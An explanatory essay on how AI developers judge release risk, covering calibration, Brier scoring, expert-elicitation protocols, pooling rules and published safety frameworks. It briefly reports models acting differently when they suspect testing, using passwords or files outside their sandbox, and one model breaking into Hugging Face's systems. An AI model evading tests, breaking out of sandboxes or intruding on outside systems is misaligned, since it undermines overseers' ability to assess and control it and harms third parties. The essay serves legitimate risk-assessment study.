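# Expert judgement and calibration in release reviews of AI models

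## What a release review decides and how its judgement could be scored

In a release review, an AI developer decides whether to release a new model or use it inside the company, and with what safeguards. A model might do serious harm by helping somebody make a biological weapon, breaking into well-defended computer systems, or working against its own operators. Developers test for these dangers before a launch, but the results are rarely conclusive, so the decision depends on the judgement of a fairly small number of people who have read them. Researchers in medicine, engineering and weather forecasting have long studied how far to trust such judgements and have developed ways to measure this. Measuring it for AI releases is harder, mostly for arithmetic reasons.

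A release review's decision usually depends on whether the model has reached a capability threshold. The developer sets this level of dangerous ability in advance and says that a model reaching it needs stronger safeguards or fuller analysis. A rule-out judgement is a judgement that the model has not yet reached the threshold.

### One review, from tests to verdict

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the language model Claude Mythos 5.1, which describes the model and its safety tests, gives a good example. One of the company's thresholds, CB-2, concerns new chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. Nobody can test that directly, so the reviewers had to work from partial evidence.

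Some of that evidence came from experts who tried to misuse the model and then rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights a world-leading expert might offer). Two chemistry experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. The biologists' median rating was 2, and nobody gave a 4.

Another exercise had a more worrying result. Five biologists with PhDs, working with people skilled at using language models, had 16 hours to devise a defence for a crop against a hypothetical engineered pathogen. Two of the five teams included specialists in plant disease. The graders could not reliably tell these teams from the generalist ones, and the best generalist team beat a specialist team on every measure. In this scenario, at least, the model made up for much of the missing expertise, which is roughly what CB-2 is about.

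Anthropic ruled the threshold out anyway, "with some uncertainty", because the model's original ideas were weak, its strategic judgement was poor, and it tended to make mistakes that only an expert would catch. On another test, about running online influence campaigns, a version of the model without safeguards scored inside the range for a threshold on harmful manipulation. The company classed that result as inconclusive because the test had probably hit its ceiling and its targets were simulated people. For CB-1, the lower threshold about known weapons, the company treated the model as having the capability, applied safeguards, and described the remaining risk as "low, but still not negligible".

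Calls like these seem to be getting harder. When Anthropic released Mythos 5, it described the CB-2 rule-out as much less clear than for previous models. Mythos 5.2 was out by November, and *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that it voiced suspicion of being under test more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic concedes that this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reads these documents closely, agreed with the CB-2 call for Mythos 5.2. But in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) he describes marginal threshold decisions as "a function of vibes" and asks what higher number would have changed the answer.

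A company can still release a model that reaches a threshold. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model meets the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened its protections and released the model, which required someone to judge that the protections were enough.

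### The factual question and the value question

A verdict such as "low, but still not negligible" combines a judgement of how likely the model, with its safeguards in place, is to contribute to a catastrophe with a judgement of whether that likelihood is small enough to go ahead. The first is a question of fact, even if nobody can answer it precisely. The second depends on how much risk people will accept for which benefits. Suppose two reviewers both put the chance of catastrophe at 1%, but one votes to release the model because it will speed up medical research and the other votes to wait. Neither has made a factual mistake, and no later event could show that either did. If one reviewer instead says 1% and the other says 5%, at least one of them is wrong about the likelihood.

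Older industries routinely separate estimating a risk from deciding whether to accept it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence, in which risk analysis works out likelihood and consequences, and risk evaluation then compares the result with criteria for what is acceptable. The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for the most advanced AI models follows the same order. In the text on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, companies that sign up first estimate the probability and severity of harm, then determine whether the risk is acceptable, and only then decide whether to proceed.

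Some industries express the acceptable amount of risk as a number. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. These figures reflect choices about how to weigh harms against benefits, how much to spend on safety and what to do about uncertainty.

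AI companies mostly set thresholds for what a model can do. Koessler and colleagues think this is reasonable for now, since estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable and capabilities are easier to evaluate. They would like companies to decide on an acceptable level of risk first and use it to help set the capability thresholds. Otherwise the choice of threshold still involves a value judgement about risk, but a reviewer who only asks whether the model has crossed the threshold may never have to think about it. They also warn that basing decisions directly on a fixed risk limit gives a company a reason to produce low estimates.

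Words like "low" make it harder to keep the two questions apart. One reader may take "low" to mean one in a hundred and another one in a million, and the word also hints that the risk is tolerable. *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (Morgan, 2014) discusses why qualitative language alone is inadequate for describing uncertainty. In its September system card, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". This acknowledges that the risk went up, but the labels don't show by what factor. The European code accepts labels such as "moderate" as well as percentages, so a company can follow it without ever stating a probability that anyone could later check.

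### Calibration, overconfidence and anchoring

Only the factual judgement can be well or badly calibrated. Calibration is how closely someone's stated confidence matches how often they are right. If a well-calibrated person calls many events 80% likely, about 80% of them happen. Overconfidence is stating more certainty than one's record supports, whether in single probabilities or in ranges. If someone gives 90% ranges for twenty unknown quantities, about eighteen of the ranges should contain the true value, but fewer will if the person is overconfident.

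Anchoring happens when a number, draft or framing that people see first pulls their estimates toward it. Many things in a release review could act as anchors. For example, Anthropic writes its system cards partly as updates to its most recent general risk report, and it ruled out an automated research threshold for Mythos 5.1 for the same reasons as for Mythos 5. Starting from the last model is sensible because it is good evidence about the next one, but an anchored reviewer would adjust too little each time. Mowshowitz similarly describes each new model as a modest improvement on the one before, and he is not convinced that the method will catch a sudden jump in advance. Readers of the finished document can't tell whether reviewers were anchored or had good reason to stay close to the previous assessment. To find out, someone would have to vary what reviewers see first and compare their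 answers.

Overconfidence is easier to measure. Suppose a reviewer marks 20 statements as 90% certain, and 14 prove true. If the reviewer were well calibrated, about 18 should have proved true. Bad luck could explain the shortfall, but if each statement independently had a 90% chance of being true, 14 or fewer would prove true only about 1% of the time.

The standard way to score such a record is the Brier score. For each statement, take the stated probability p, subtract the outcome (1 if the statement proved true, 0 if it proved false) and square the difference. Then average over all the statements:

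Brier score = average of (p − outcome)²

A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 1. Each of the reviewer's 14 correct statements adds (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, and each of the 6 wrong ones adds 0.9², or 0.81. The total is 5.00, and dividing by 20 gives 0.25, the same score as someone who knows nothing and says 50% every time.

Now suppose the reviewer had marked the same 20 statements as 70% certain. The accuracy, meaning the share that proved true, is still 14 out of 20. But the Brier score falls to 0.21, because each wrong statement now costs 0.49 where it used to cost 0.81. The knowledge is the same and only the stated confidence has changed. In general, if someone says p about every statement and a share q of them prove true, the score comes to

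(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term, here 0.2² or 0.04, is the penalty for miscalibration, and it is zero only when p equals q. The score therefore encourages honest reporting, because people get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

A third reviewer might do better still by marking ten of the statements as 90% certain, of which nine prove true, and the other ten as 50%, of which five prove true. Again 14 statements are true and the calibration is perfect, but the Brier score is 0.17. This reviewer is better at telling the likely statements from the unlikely ones, a skill forecasters call resolution. The Behavioural Insights Team, a research consultancy, argues for calibration as the main yardstick of good judgement, partly on the grounds that most people can learn it and few can learn to forecast brilliantly. That may be right for everyday decisions, but calibration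 isn't quite enough for a release review, because the reviewer who said 70% about everything was perfectly calibrated and could not have told a colleague which six statements to worry about.

### Why a clean record is weak evidence

Release reviewers can't be scored this way because nobody has a list of 20 resolved statements about AI catastrophes, and a useful list would require some catastrophes to have happened. A company may have a run of releases after which nothing terrible happened, which could be mistaken for a track record.

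A simple model gives every release the same risk of catastrophe, independent of the others. If that risk is 1%, the chance of 30 releases without a catastrophe is 0.99^30, or 74%. If the risk is 5%, the chance is still 21%.

| True risk per release | Chance of no catastrophe in 30 releases |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 97% |
| 1% | 74% |
| 5% | 21% |
| 10% | 4% |

A clean record over 30 releases is about three and a half times as likely if the risk of catastrophe per release is 1% as it is if the risk is 5%. Someone who started out thinking the two equally plausible should now be 78% confident in the lower figure. That is weak support given the stakes, since at 5% a company should expect one or two catastrophes in every 30 releases. At the usual 95% confidence level, 30 clean releases rule out only risks above about 9.5% per release. Ruling out a 1% risk would take 299 clean releases, and showing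 that the risk is below one in 10,000, the upper figure from the British nuclear industry, would take about 30,000.

The Brier score doesn't help for forecasts of rare catastrophes. After 30 clean releases, a reviewer who said "no risk at all" every time has a perfect score of 0, while one who said 1% has 0.0001 and one who said 5% has 0.0025, so the most reckless reviewer gets the best score. If one of the 30 releases had led to a catastrophe, all three would score about 0.033, differing only in the fourth decimal place.

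The real situation is worse than this calculation suggests, because each model is usually more capable than the last, so thirty safe launches of weaker models may reveal little about the next one. Safeguards also change the outcome. If no major cyberattack follows the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's protections may have held, the model may have been less dangerous than the company judged, or no capable attacker may have tried. Rule-out judgements have a similar problem. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2 but still restricted access to its advanced biology abilities. The restriction was prudent, but it also removed most of the evidence that could have shown the rule-out to be mistaken.

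When a company holds a model back, nobody can observe what would have happened after its release. A reviewer who puts the risk at 20% and persuades colleagues not to release will never learn whether that was wise or too cautious. The record of outcomes therefore includes only models that somebody thought safe enough to release.

A well-known comparison, which the Behavioural Insights Team takes from Morgan's paper, suggests that people judge probabilities badly without feedback. Nine physicians made more than 1,500 judgements about whether patients had pneumonia, and when they were 80% sure, they were correct about 20% of the time. When American weather forecasters gave an 80% chance of rain, it rained 80% of the time. The consultancy attributes the difference to feedback, which forecasters get within hours. That's plausible, but the two groups differ in other ways. A doctor who fears missing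 a dangerous illness may lean towards diagnosing it, in which case part of the gap comes from a value judgement influencing a factual one. Release reviewers could lean in either direction, and they get less feedback than the doctors did.

### Scoring the same people on questions that get answers

When outcomes are missing, reciprocal scoring can instead give people a good score for estimates that match those of another group. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes an experiment by Karger and colleagues, who randomly assigned people to reciprocal scoring, ordinary scoring against the truth, or plain introspection. Reciprocal scoring produced significantly more accurate answers than introspection, and its accuracy differed only slightly, and not significantly, from that of ordinary scoring.

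The organisers of the XPT, a forecasting tournament about long-run dangers to humanity, used a related method and asked participants to predict one another's forecasts. Some participants were superforecasters, generalists with a record of unusually accurate predictions in scored tournaments. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the fifth of superforecasters who predicted others best put the risk of human extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, while the fifth who predicted others worst put it at 7%. This doesn't show that the first group's estimate is more accurate, even though they seem to understand the other side's arguments. If everyone on a panel shares the same mistake, those who share it most closely will score best. That is a problem for a small group of people who work for the same company and have read the same test results, because they may share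 mistakes.

A simpler remedy is to score the same people on related questions that do get answers. Before the tests of Mythos 5.2, each reviewer could have written down a probability that the model would use passwords or files from outside its sandbox, the sealed test environment, in fewer than 5% of scenarios. The previous version had done so in 21%, and the new one did so in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security. Reviewers could also estimate the probability that outside testers will find a serious way past the safeguards within three months, or that the next panel of biologists will give a median rating above 2. Questions like these resolve in weeks, and a few dozen are enough to reveal overconfidence like that in the 20-statement example.

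The Behavioural Insights Team recommends this habit to organisations in general. Each person logs a probability before the decision, and before the group reaches a consensus, so that nobody can misremember it afterwards. Some structured methods for questioning experts formalise this with questions whose answers the organisers already know. A company that signs the European code has another reason to try it, because the safety margin in its risk decisions must account for the uncertainties of its assessments. The Future of Life Institute text lists the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" as an example, and a company without scored judgements has very little evidence of that accuracy.

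The value of these scores depends on whether skill on related questions that can be checked carries over to the questions that matter, and it may not carry over far. The bridge players whom researchers found to be almost perfectly calibrated were making judgements about bridge. A reviewer who is good at predicting test scores could be poor at guessing what a determined attacker will do with a released model. The checkable questions also mostly concern fairly common events, while the feared events are rare. The test is still worth running, because a bad result is informative even if a good one is not. If a reviewer's 90% statements about test results come true 70% of the time, the company has little reason to trust that reviewer's 99% on a question nobody can check.

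## How structured methods combine experts' estimates

A release review usually has to combine several people's opinions into one answer. An open meeting that continues until everyone agrees tends to favour whoever speaks first, speaks loudest or is most senior. Structured expert elicitation replaces that meeting with a fixed procedure for obtaining and combining numerical estimates, and most of its steps are designed to limit a known bias.

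*Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (O'Hagan, 2019) describes three procedures that the European Food Safety Authority recommends: Delphi, the Sheffield framework and Cooke's Classical Model. A fourth, IDEA, is a version of Delphi with more discussion. In all four, the experts first write down their estimates privately. The procedures then differ mainly in whether the experts talk to each other and whether a group or a formula produces the final number. According to *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts* (Hanea, Hemming and Nane, 2021), nobody has compared them in a large enough experiment to say which is best, and much of the case for each therefore rests on argument.

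### Delphi

In a classic Delphi exercise, the experts usually don't meet. Each sends an estimate to an organiser, who sends back an anonymous summary of everyone's answers. The experts can then revise their estimates. Some organisers run a fixed number of rounds, while others continue until the answers stop changing. The organiser then uses a formula, often a plain average, to combine the final estimates.

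Anonymity is meant to stop people deferring to senior or forceful colleagues. In a release review, an engineer could estimate a risk at 5% without knowing that the head of the department had said 0.1%, and could later change their own estimate without embarrassment.

Delphi gives the experts little chance to question each other, and its written instructions are easy to misread. When the European Food Safety Authority first tried a version that asked for probabilities, it emailed the experts detailed instructions, and O'Hagan reports that their answers showed they had either not read or not fully understood them. The summary between rounds may also anchor the experts' next estimates. Experiments can test whether the rounds improve calibration.

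### IDEA

IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, recommends 10 to 20 participants with varied backgrounds. It recommends variety because age, publications and peer recommendations are poor guides to who will judge well.

In the first round the experts investigate the question and answer it alone. The organisers hold most background data back until afterwards, since people can anchor on figures in it, even irrelevant ones. Suppose the question is how many serious ways past a model's safeguards outside testers will find in three months. Each expert answers four questions, in this order:

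1. What is the lowest plausible number?
2. What is the highest plausible number?
3. What is your best estimate?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the range you gave contains the true number?

Asking for the limits first makes experts consider how the answer could turn out unusually low or high. If they gave their best estimate first, they might anchor on it and make the range too narrow. The word "plausible" discourages limits too wide to be informative. The confidence floor is 50% because someone who is 40% confident in a range is claiming that the truth probably lies outside it, which experts rarely believe.

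One person may now have given a 60% range and another a 90% range, so the organisers rescale them all to a common level, usually 80% or 90%:

Lower limit = B − (B − L) × S/C

Upper limit = B + (U − B) × S/C

Here B is the best estimate, L and U are the lowest and highest estimates, C is the expert's stated confidence and S is the common confidence level. If an expert gives a lowest estimate of 2, a highest of 12 and a best of 5, with 60% confidence, then S/C for an 80% range is 80/60, or about 1.33. The lower limit becomes 5 − 3 × 1.33, or 1, and the upper limit becomes 5 + 7 × 1.33, or about 14.3. If a limit is impossible, such as a negative number of attacks, the organisers replace it with the nearest possible value.

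Participants often ask why they have to state a confidence level that the organisers then change. Hemming and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were less overconfident when they chose the level themselves. The rescaling rule is crude. If an expert's uncertainty followed a bell curve, moving from 60% to 80% confidence would require a range about 1.5 times as wide, but the rule makes it only 1.33 times as wide. Hemming and colleagues use it because it is easy to explain, and they tell experts to correct any rescaled range that misrepresents their view.

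Many of the questions that matter most in a release review are about one-off events, such as whether a model will contribute to a major attack within a year. For these, the organisers drop the fourth question, so experts give their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability but don't have to say how confident they are about their own degree of belief. Hanea and colleagues would use only the best estimate in later calculations. They ask for the other two to make experts think harder about it, an idea they call sensible but insufficiently tested.

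The experts then see one another's answers under code names and discuss them. A facilitator asks those with the highest and lowest estimates to explain their reasoning. The discussion is meant to share evidence and clear up misunderstandings, and the experts don't have to agree. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) describes an exercise about the Great Barrier Reef in which one participant realised during the discussion that an estimate of 60 starfish should have been 0.6. A release panel could have a similar problem if one reviewer took "serious harm" to mean a single death and another took it to mean thousands.

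Finally, each expert makes a second private estimate, and the organisers average the lowest, highest and best estimates separately. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses this procedure to estimate the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks.

### The Sheffield framework

The Sheffield framework, which O'Hagan helped develop, ends with the group agreeing on one probability distribution, a curve showing how likely each possible value is. The framework works best with about four to eight experts. O'Hagan advises organisers not to invite anyone who will naturally defer to another participant, but such deference may be hard to avoid when all the reviewers work for the same company.

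The experts start by reading a dossier of the relevant evidence, to which they can add. The dossier is meant to counter availability, the tendency to judge by whatever comes to mind most easily, such as a recent incident or one's own experiment. IDEA's organisers withhold such material because they worry about a different bias, anchoring. A release panel can hardly judge a model without its test results, but it could read them without a draft verdict attached.

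Each expert then privately writes down a plausible range. To counter overconfidence, the facilitator asks them to imagine being told that the true value lies just outside the range, and to widen it if they would believe this. The experts next estimate the median, which the true value is equally likely to fall above or below, and then the lower and upper quartiles, which with the median divide the possible values into four equally likely parts.

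The facilitator avoids suggesting any numbers at this stage because they can influence the experts' estimates. O'Hagan showed this in an experiment that asked people taking his courses about the number of Muslims counted in England and Wales in the 2011 census. About 90 people first gave the probability that the figure was above 8 million and then the probability that it was above 2 million. A similar number answered in the reverse order. Those who saw 8 million first gave higher probabilities, on average, for both questions.

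He prefers quartiles to 95% ranges because people seem to treat "95%" as another way of saying "very likely". In a small exercise about a taxi journey to Heathrow, participants' first upper limits averaged about 90 minutes, whether he asked for a limit they were 95% sure of or one they were "almost sure" of.

After the experts submit their private estimates, the facilitator reveals them and the experts argue about the differences. The facilitator then asks what a rational impartial observer might believe after seeing the estimates and hearing the discussion. The experts themselves don't have to agree. For this step, the facilitator often picks three values and asks for the probability that the quantity falls above or below each, because experts asked for a median again might haggle over their original ones.

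The facilitator then fits a curve to these answers, and the group approves or adjusts it. Practice varies. In the *Update of the Scientific Opinion on the risks to plant health*, which concerns a bacterium that attacks plants, the experts agreed on the outer range as a group before anyone judged the median.

Throughout, the facilitator looks for groupthink, which here means a group becoming more certain than its evidence warrants because its members want to agree. O'Hagan gives an example from his work for the British health department on long-term illness among people over 85. The group gave a 20% chance that the rate would rise by more than 4% by 2035, although only one of the five experts had privately put the chance below 25%. He says he questioned the figure and the experts had reasons for it, but the written record omits those reasons, so a reader can't tell whether the change was justified.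 A company that published only its panel's final estimate would leave readers in the same position.

### Cooke's Classical Model

The Classical Model combines experts' estimates without requiring the experts to discuss them. Analysts score the experts on calibration questions, whose answers the organisers know or soon will, and give more weight to the experts who score better. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) recommends at least 15 such questions, although ten is the most common number.

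For every question, the expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. The expert thinks there is a 5% chance that the truth is below the first number, a 50% chance that it is below the second and a 5% chance that it is above the third. These three numbers divide the possible answers into four intervals. If the expert is well calibrated, then over many questions 5% of the true answers should fall in the lowest interval, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest.

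The calibration score measures how far the expert's results are from that pattern:

I(s, p) = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)

Calibration score = probability that χ² is greater than 2M × I(s, p)

The p's are the expected shares (0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05), the s's are the shares of true answers that fell in each interval, M is the number of calibration questions and ln is the natural logarithm. I(s, p) is zero for a perfect match and grows as the match gets worse. The symbol χ² stands for a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom, which describes roughly how large a mismatch luck alone would produce. The score is therefore the approximate probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance, so a score near zero means that luck is a poor explanation for the mismatch.

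An expert could do well on this score by giving very wide ranges, so there is also an information score. For one question it is:

0.05 ln(0.05/r₁) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₂) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₃) + 0.05 ln(0.05/r₄)

Each r is the share of a background range that one of the expert's four intervals covers. For percentages, the background range can be 0 to 100. Otherwise it runs from the lowest 5th percentile to the highest 95th percentile that any expert gave. The analysts extend it if necessary to include a known true answer, then add a margin, usually 10%, at each end. An expert scores zero for spreading probability evenly over the whole range and more for concentrating it. The analysts average the scores over all the questions.

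Expert i then gets the weight

wᵢ = (Calᵢ × Infᵢ × 1ᵢ) / (the sum of the same product over all experts)

Cal is the calibration score and Inf is the information score. The term 1ᵢ equals 1 if the calibration score is at least a cut-off, α, and 0 otherwise. The combined forecast is the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions. Analysts can set α at a value such as 0.05, or choose the value that gives the combined forecast the best score on the calibration questions.

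Suppose three reviewers answer ten calibration questions about percentages. For simplicity, each gives ranges that are equally informative every time, and the true answers fall evenly on both sides of their medians. With α at 0.05, the weights are:

| Reviewer | Typical percentiles (5th, 50th, 95th) | True answers outside the range | Calibration score | Information score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
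| A | 30, 50, 70 | 2 of 10 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 80% |
| B | 40, 50, 60 | 4 of 10 | 0.10 | 1.15 | 20% |
| C | 46, 50, 54 | 6 of 10 | 0.002 | 1.96 | 0% |

C sounds the most precise but falls below the calibration cut-off and so gets no weight. Even without the cut-off, C would get less than 1% of the weight, because calibration scores vary far more than information scores. B passes the cut-off even though four of B's ten 90% ranges missed the true value, which shows that a test with only ten questions is lenient.

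Small differences in the calibration score mean little. Hanea and Nane describe two hypothetical experts who gave identical ranges on ten questions. One expert's medians were exactly right on four of the questions, yet that expert scored 0.39 and the other scored 0.83. The exact matches all counted towards the same interval, which left too many true values in that interval.

Analysts designed and tested the Classical Model mainly for quantities, such as a success rate or a number of incidents, which limits its use in release reviews. Cooke proposed a version for the probabilities of events, but it needs many more calibration questions and has rarely been used. Hanea and Nane warn against mixing the two kinds of question or assuming that experts who are good at one are also good at the other. A company could use the Classical Model to estimate how often attackers will get past a safeguard,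 but it couldn't simply apply the resulting weights to its reviewers' estimates of the probability of a catastrophe.

### When the pooling rule decides the answer

Delphi, IDEA and the Classical Model all end with a formula for combining estimates, known as a pooling rule. The choice of rule can affect the result as much as the estimates themselves. Suppose five reviewers put the probability of some serious harm at 0.1%, 1%, 1%, 5% and 20%, and the company will accept at most 2%.

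| Pooling rule | Combined estimate | Within the 2% limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 1% | Yes |
| Average on the log-odds scale | about 1.7% | Yes |
| Plain average | 5.4% | No |

If five experts give estimates of 0.1%, 1%, 1%, 5% and 20%, the median is the middle estimate, 1%. The plain average is the sum, 27.1%, divided by five, or about 5.4%. A third rule averages the logarithms of the odds. The analyst turns each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), and takes the natural logarithm, which gives about −6.9, −4.6, −4.6, −2.9 and −1.4. The average of these is about −4.1, which converts back to a probability of about 1.7%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) calls this third rule logarithmic pooling and the plain average linear pooling.

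The two averages are sensitive to different reviewers. If the most worried reviewer had said 2% instead of 20%, the plain average would fall to 1.8%, within the limit. If the least worried had said 0.001% instead of 0.1%, the plain average would stay at 5.4%, but the log-odds average would drop from 1.7% to 0.7%. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) shows how strongly a very low estimate can pull down the log-odds average with the example of 0.1% and 50%, which pool to about 3% on the log-odds scale but have a plain average of about 25%. The median would stay the same after either change to the reviewers' estimates, and even if the most worried reviewer became certain of disaster.

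The right rule depends on why the reviewers disagree, as *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) shows for pairs of estimates. The plain average is correct when each estimate describes a different possible situation, only one of which is real. If each of the five reviewers has a different theory of how attackers would use the model, and the theories are equally likely to be right, there is a one in five chance that the harm has a 20% probability. That alone contributes 4 percentage points to the average, which is enough to break the limit. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of someone who hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another and doesn't know which to trust. The plain average is 5.5%, while averaging on the log-odds scale gives 3.2%.

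Averaging log odds makes more sense when reviewers read the same evidence, because it can be seen as averaging the strength of the evidence they report. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) sets out this interpretation. Tammet and colleagues find that averaging log odds is also exactly right for two overconfident people with independent evidence who each report log odds twice as large as their evidence justifies.

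If the reviewers had independent evidence and reported it accurately, the analyst should start from the odds that everyone held beforehand and multiply them by how much each person's evidence changed them, instead of using either average. Extending Tammet and colleagues' formula to the five people in the example, who all began at 1%, gives about 11%. Release reviewers mostly read the same test results, so this calculation would usually count the same evidence several times. But the example shows that even the plain average isn't always the cautious choice.

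Tammet and colleagues prove that, for two estimates, the plain average, the log-odds average and simple multiplication of the odds always fall on the same side of 50%. They can still fall on different sides of a 2% risk limit. Koessler and colleagues worry that companies might produce low estimates to meet a risk limit. The same worry applies to pooling, because a company that picked its rule after seeing the estimates could use the same estimates to pass or fail a model. To prevent this, the company would have to commit to a rule beforehand, and ideally publish the individual estimates as well.

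### Should the experts have to agree?

Suppose the reviewer at 20% has noticed that the tests missed an entire route to harm. A plain average gives that reviewer's estimate a fifth of the weight, whether the observation is decisive or mistaken. In a discussion, the reviewers can check the observation and then change their estimates a lot or not at all. This is a good reason to hold a discussion, but IDEA includes one without requiring agreement, so requiring agreement needs a further justification.

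O'Hagan asks of any combined estimate, "Whose probability distribution is this?", because a pooled number may not match what anyone believes. He also cites a result that no fixed pooling rule can satisfy two reasonable consistency requirements at once. In the Sheffield framework, the number at least represents what an impartial observer might think, and the experts who heard the arguments decide how much each argument should count. The group can also give reasons for the number, which would be useful to a company that has to explain a release.

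The case against seeking consensus is that the wish to agree can create false confidence. Junior people may keep quiet, and a few like-minded colleagues may dominate. A single agreed figure also hides how far apart the experts were, so a decision-maker would not know if five estimates had ranged from 0.1% to 20%. Hanea and colleagues, citing Morgan, note that it may be better not to combine estimates at all when the disagreement comes from rival schools of thought. In their reef study, Hemming and colleagues complain that influential environmental bodies tell expert groups to reach consensus without explaining how, which has led people to assume wrongly that consensus should be the goal.

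Asking experts to take the perspective of an impartial observer is clever because nobody has to give up their own opinion. O'Hagan says that, in his experience, groups who do this have never failed to agree. This may show that the method works well, but it could also mean that people in a workshop will agree on almost anything if asked, in which case we can learn little about the evidence from their agreement.

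Inside an AI company, the second possibility is hard to dismiss. The reviewers work for the same employer toward the same launch date, and some may report to others on the panel. Hanea and colleagues say the facilitator should preferably have no stake in the decision, which an employee would struggle to satisfy. Discussion followed by private second estimates seems safer in this setting. The panel could still write a joint explanation, as long as it kept the individual estimates.

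### Should better scorers count for more?

Equal weighting treats an expert whose 90% ranges usually miss the truth the same as one whose ranges usually contain it. Weighting by job title or reputation doesn't solve this, since both are poor guides to judgement. Supporters of the Classical Model argue that the way estimates are combined should be tested empirically, like any other scientific procedure. The experts accept the scoring rule before they know whom it will favour, so they agree on the method without having to agree on the answer. Cooke calls this rational consensus.

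The main objection to weighting experts by score is that the calibration questions may measure the wrong skill. Ideally, the questions are about events in the same field whose outcomes will be known soon after the exercise. When such questions aren't available, analysts use recent unpublished data or neighbouring subjects instead, and Hanea and Nane admit that nobody knows how well experts can extrapolate from one area to another. If skill at predicting test results doesn't carry over to AI catastrophes, the method could give little or no weight to the one expert who understands the danger, while still appearing scientifically rigorous.

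The scores are also noisy, and the optimised version of the method can give all the weight to one or two experts. The method relies on experts' 5th and 95th percentiles, and O'Hagan's taxi exercise gives reason to doubt that people can judge these.

Defenders reply that "weight zero does not mean value zero". Every expert's ranges help set the background range, and an expert may receive no weight only because others have already contributed the same information. In a study of melting ice sheets, two experts received all the weight. When the analysts removed a third expert, who had received none, the calibration score of the combined forecast fell from 0.7 to 0.3. That supports keeping unweighted experts on the panel, but it doesn't help much if the discarded estimate was the correct warning.

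A panel can ask calibration questions without using the scores as weights. Hanea and colleagues point out that the answers let organisers compare different ways of combining the experts' estimates, including equal weighting. Using the questions only for comparison may suit a release review better, because a reviewer who did badly on questions about test results would still have a full say on how the model might cause harm.

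## What developers and governments publish about release decisions

A company could use any of these methods in its release reviews without telling anyone, so outsiders have to rely on what it publishes. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework, a document that sets out which dangers the company looks for and who decides what to do about them. The frameworks are fairly clear about who makes the final decision, but they contain much less about how those people reach it from the test results, the step that overconfidence and anchoring would affect.

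### OpenAI

At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group makes the first recommendation. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes it as an internal group of leaders from different parts of the company. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group reviews evidence about what a model can do and a separate report on whether its safeguards work. It then assesses the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains with the safeguards in place, and advises the company's leadership on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. Leadership can approve or reject the recommendation.

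The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board oversees the company's release decisions. In *Update on safety and security practices*, OpenAI named Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, as the committee's chair. The committee and the full board can delay a launch. But OpenAI's leaders brief the committee on the safety evaluations, so its members may well hear the leaders' conclusion together with the evidence for it. Giving members the evidence first would help them avoid anchoring on that conclusion.

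OpenAI added more steps after July 2026, when one of its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes three stages: research, use by OpenAI's own staff, and release to the public. A model must pass a safety review to move to the next stage. During research the company relies mostly on sealed test environments and monitoring, because it can't yet be sure how the model will behave. Later it relies more on the model's alignment, meaning its tendency to do what its developers intend. The document also mentions the advisory group and the board committee, but OpenAI writes only that its determinations "may be" reviewed with the group, so it's unclear how many are.

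These reviews sometimes stop a release or internal work on a model. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that OpenAI had paused internal work on an earlier Astra model in August. These decisions are better evidence that the process works than an organisation chart, but they don't show how confident the reviewers were or whether they agreed.

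OpenAI has also started to use safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that in September OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. By November OpenAI listed them among its new processes.

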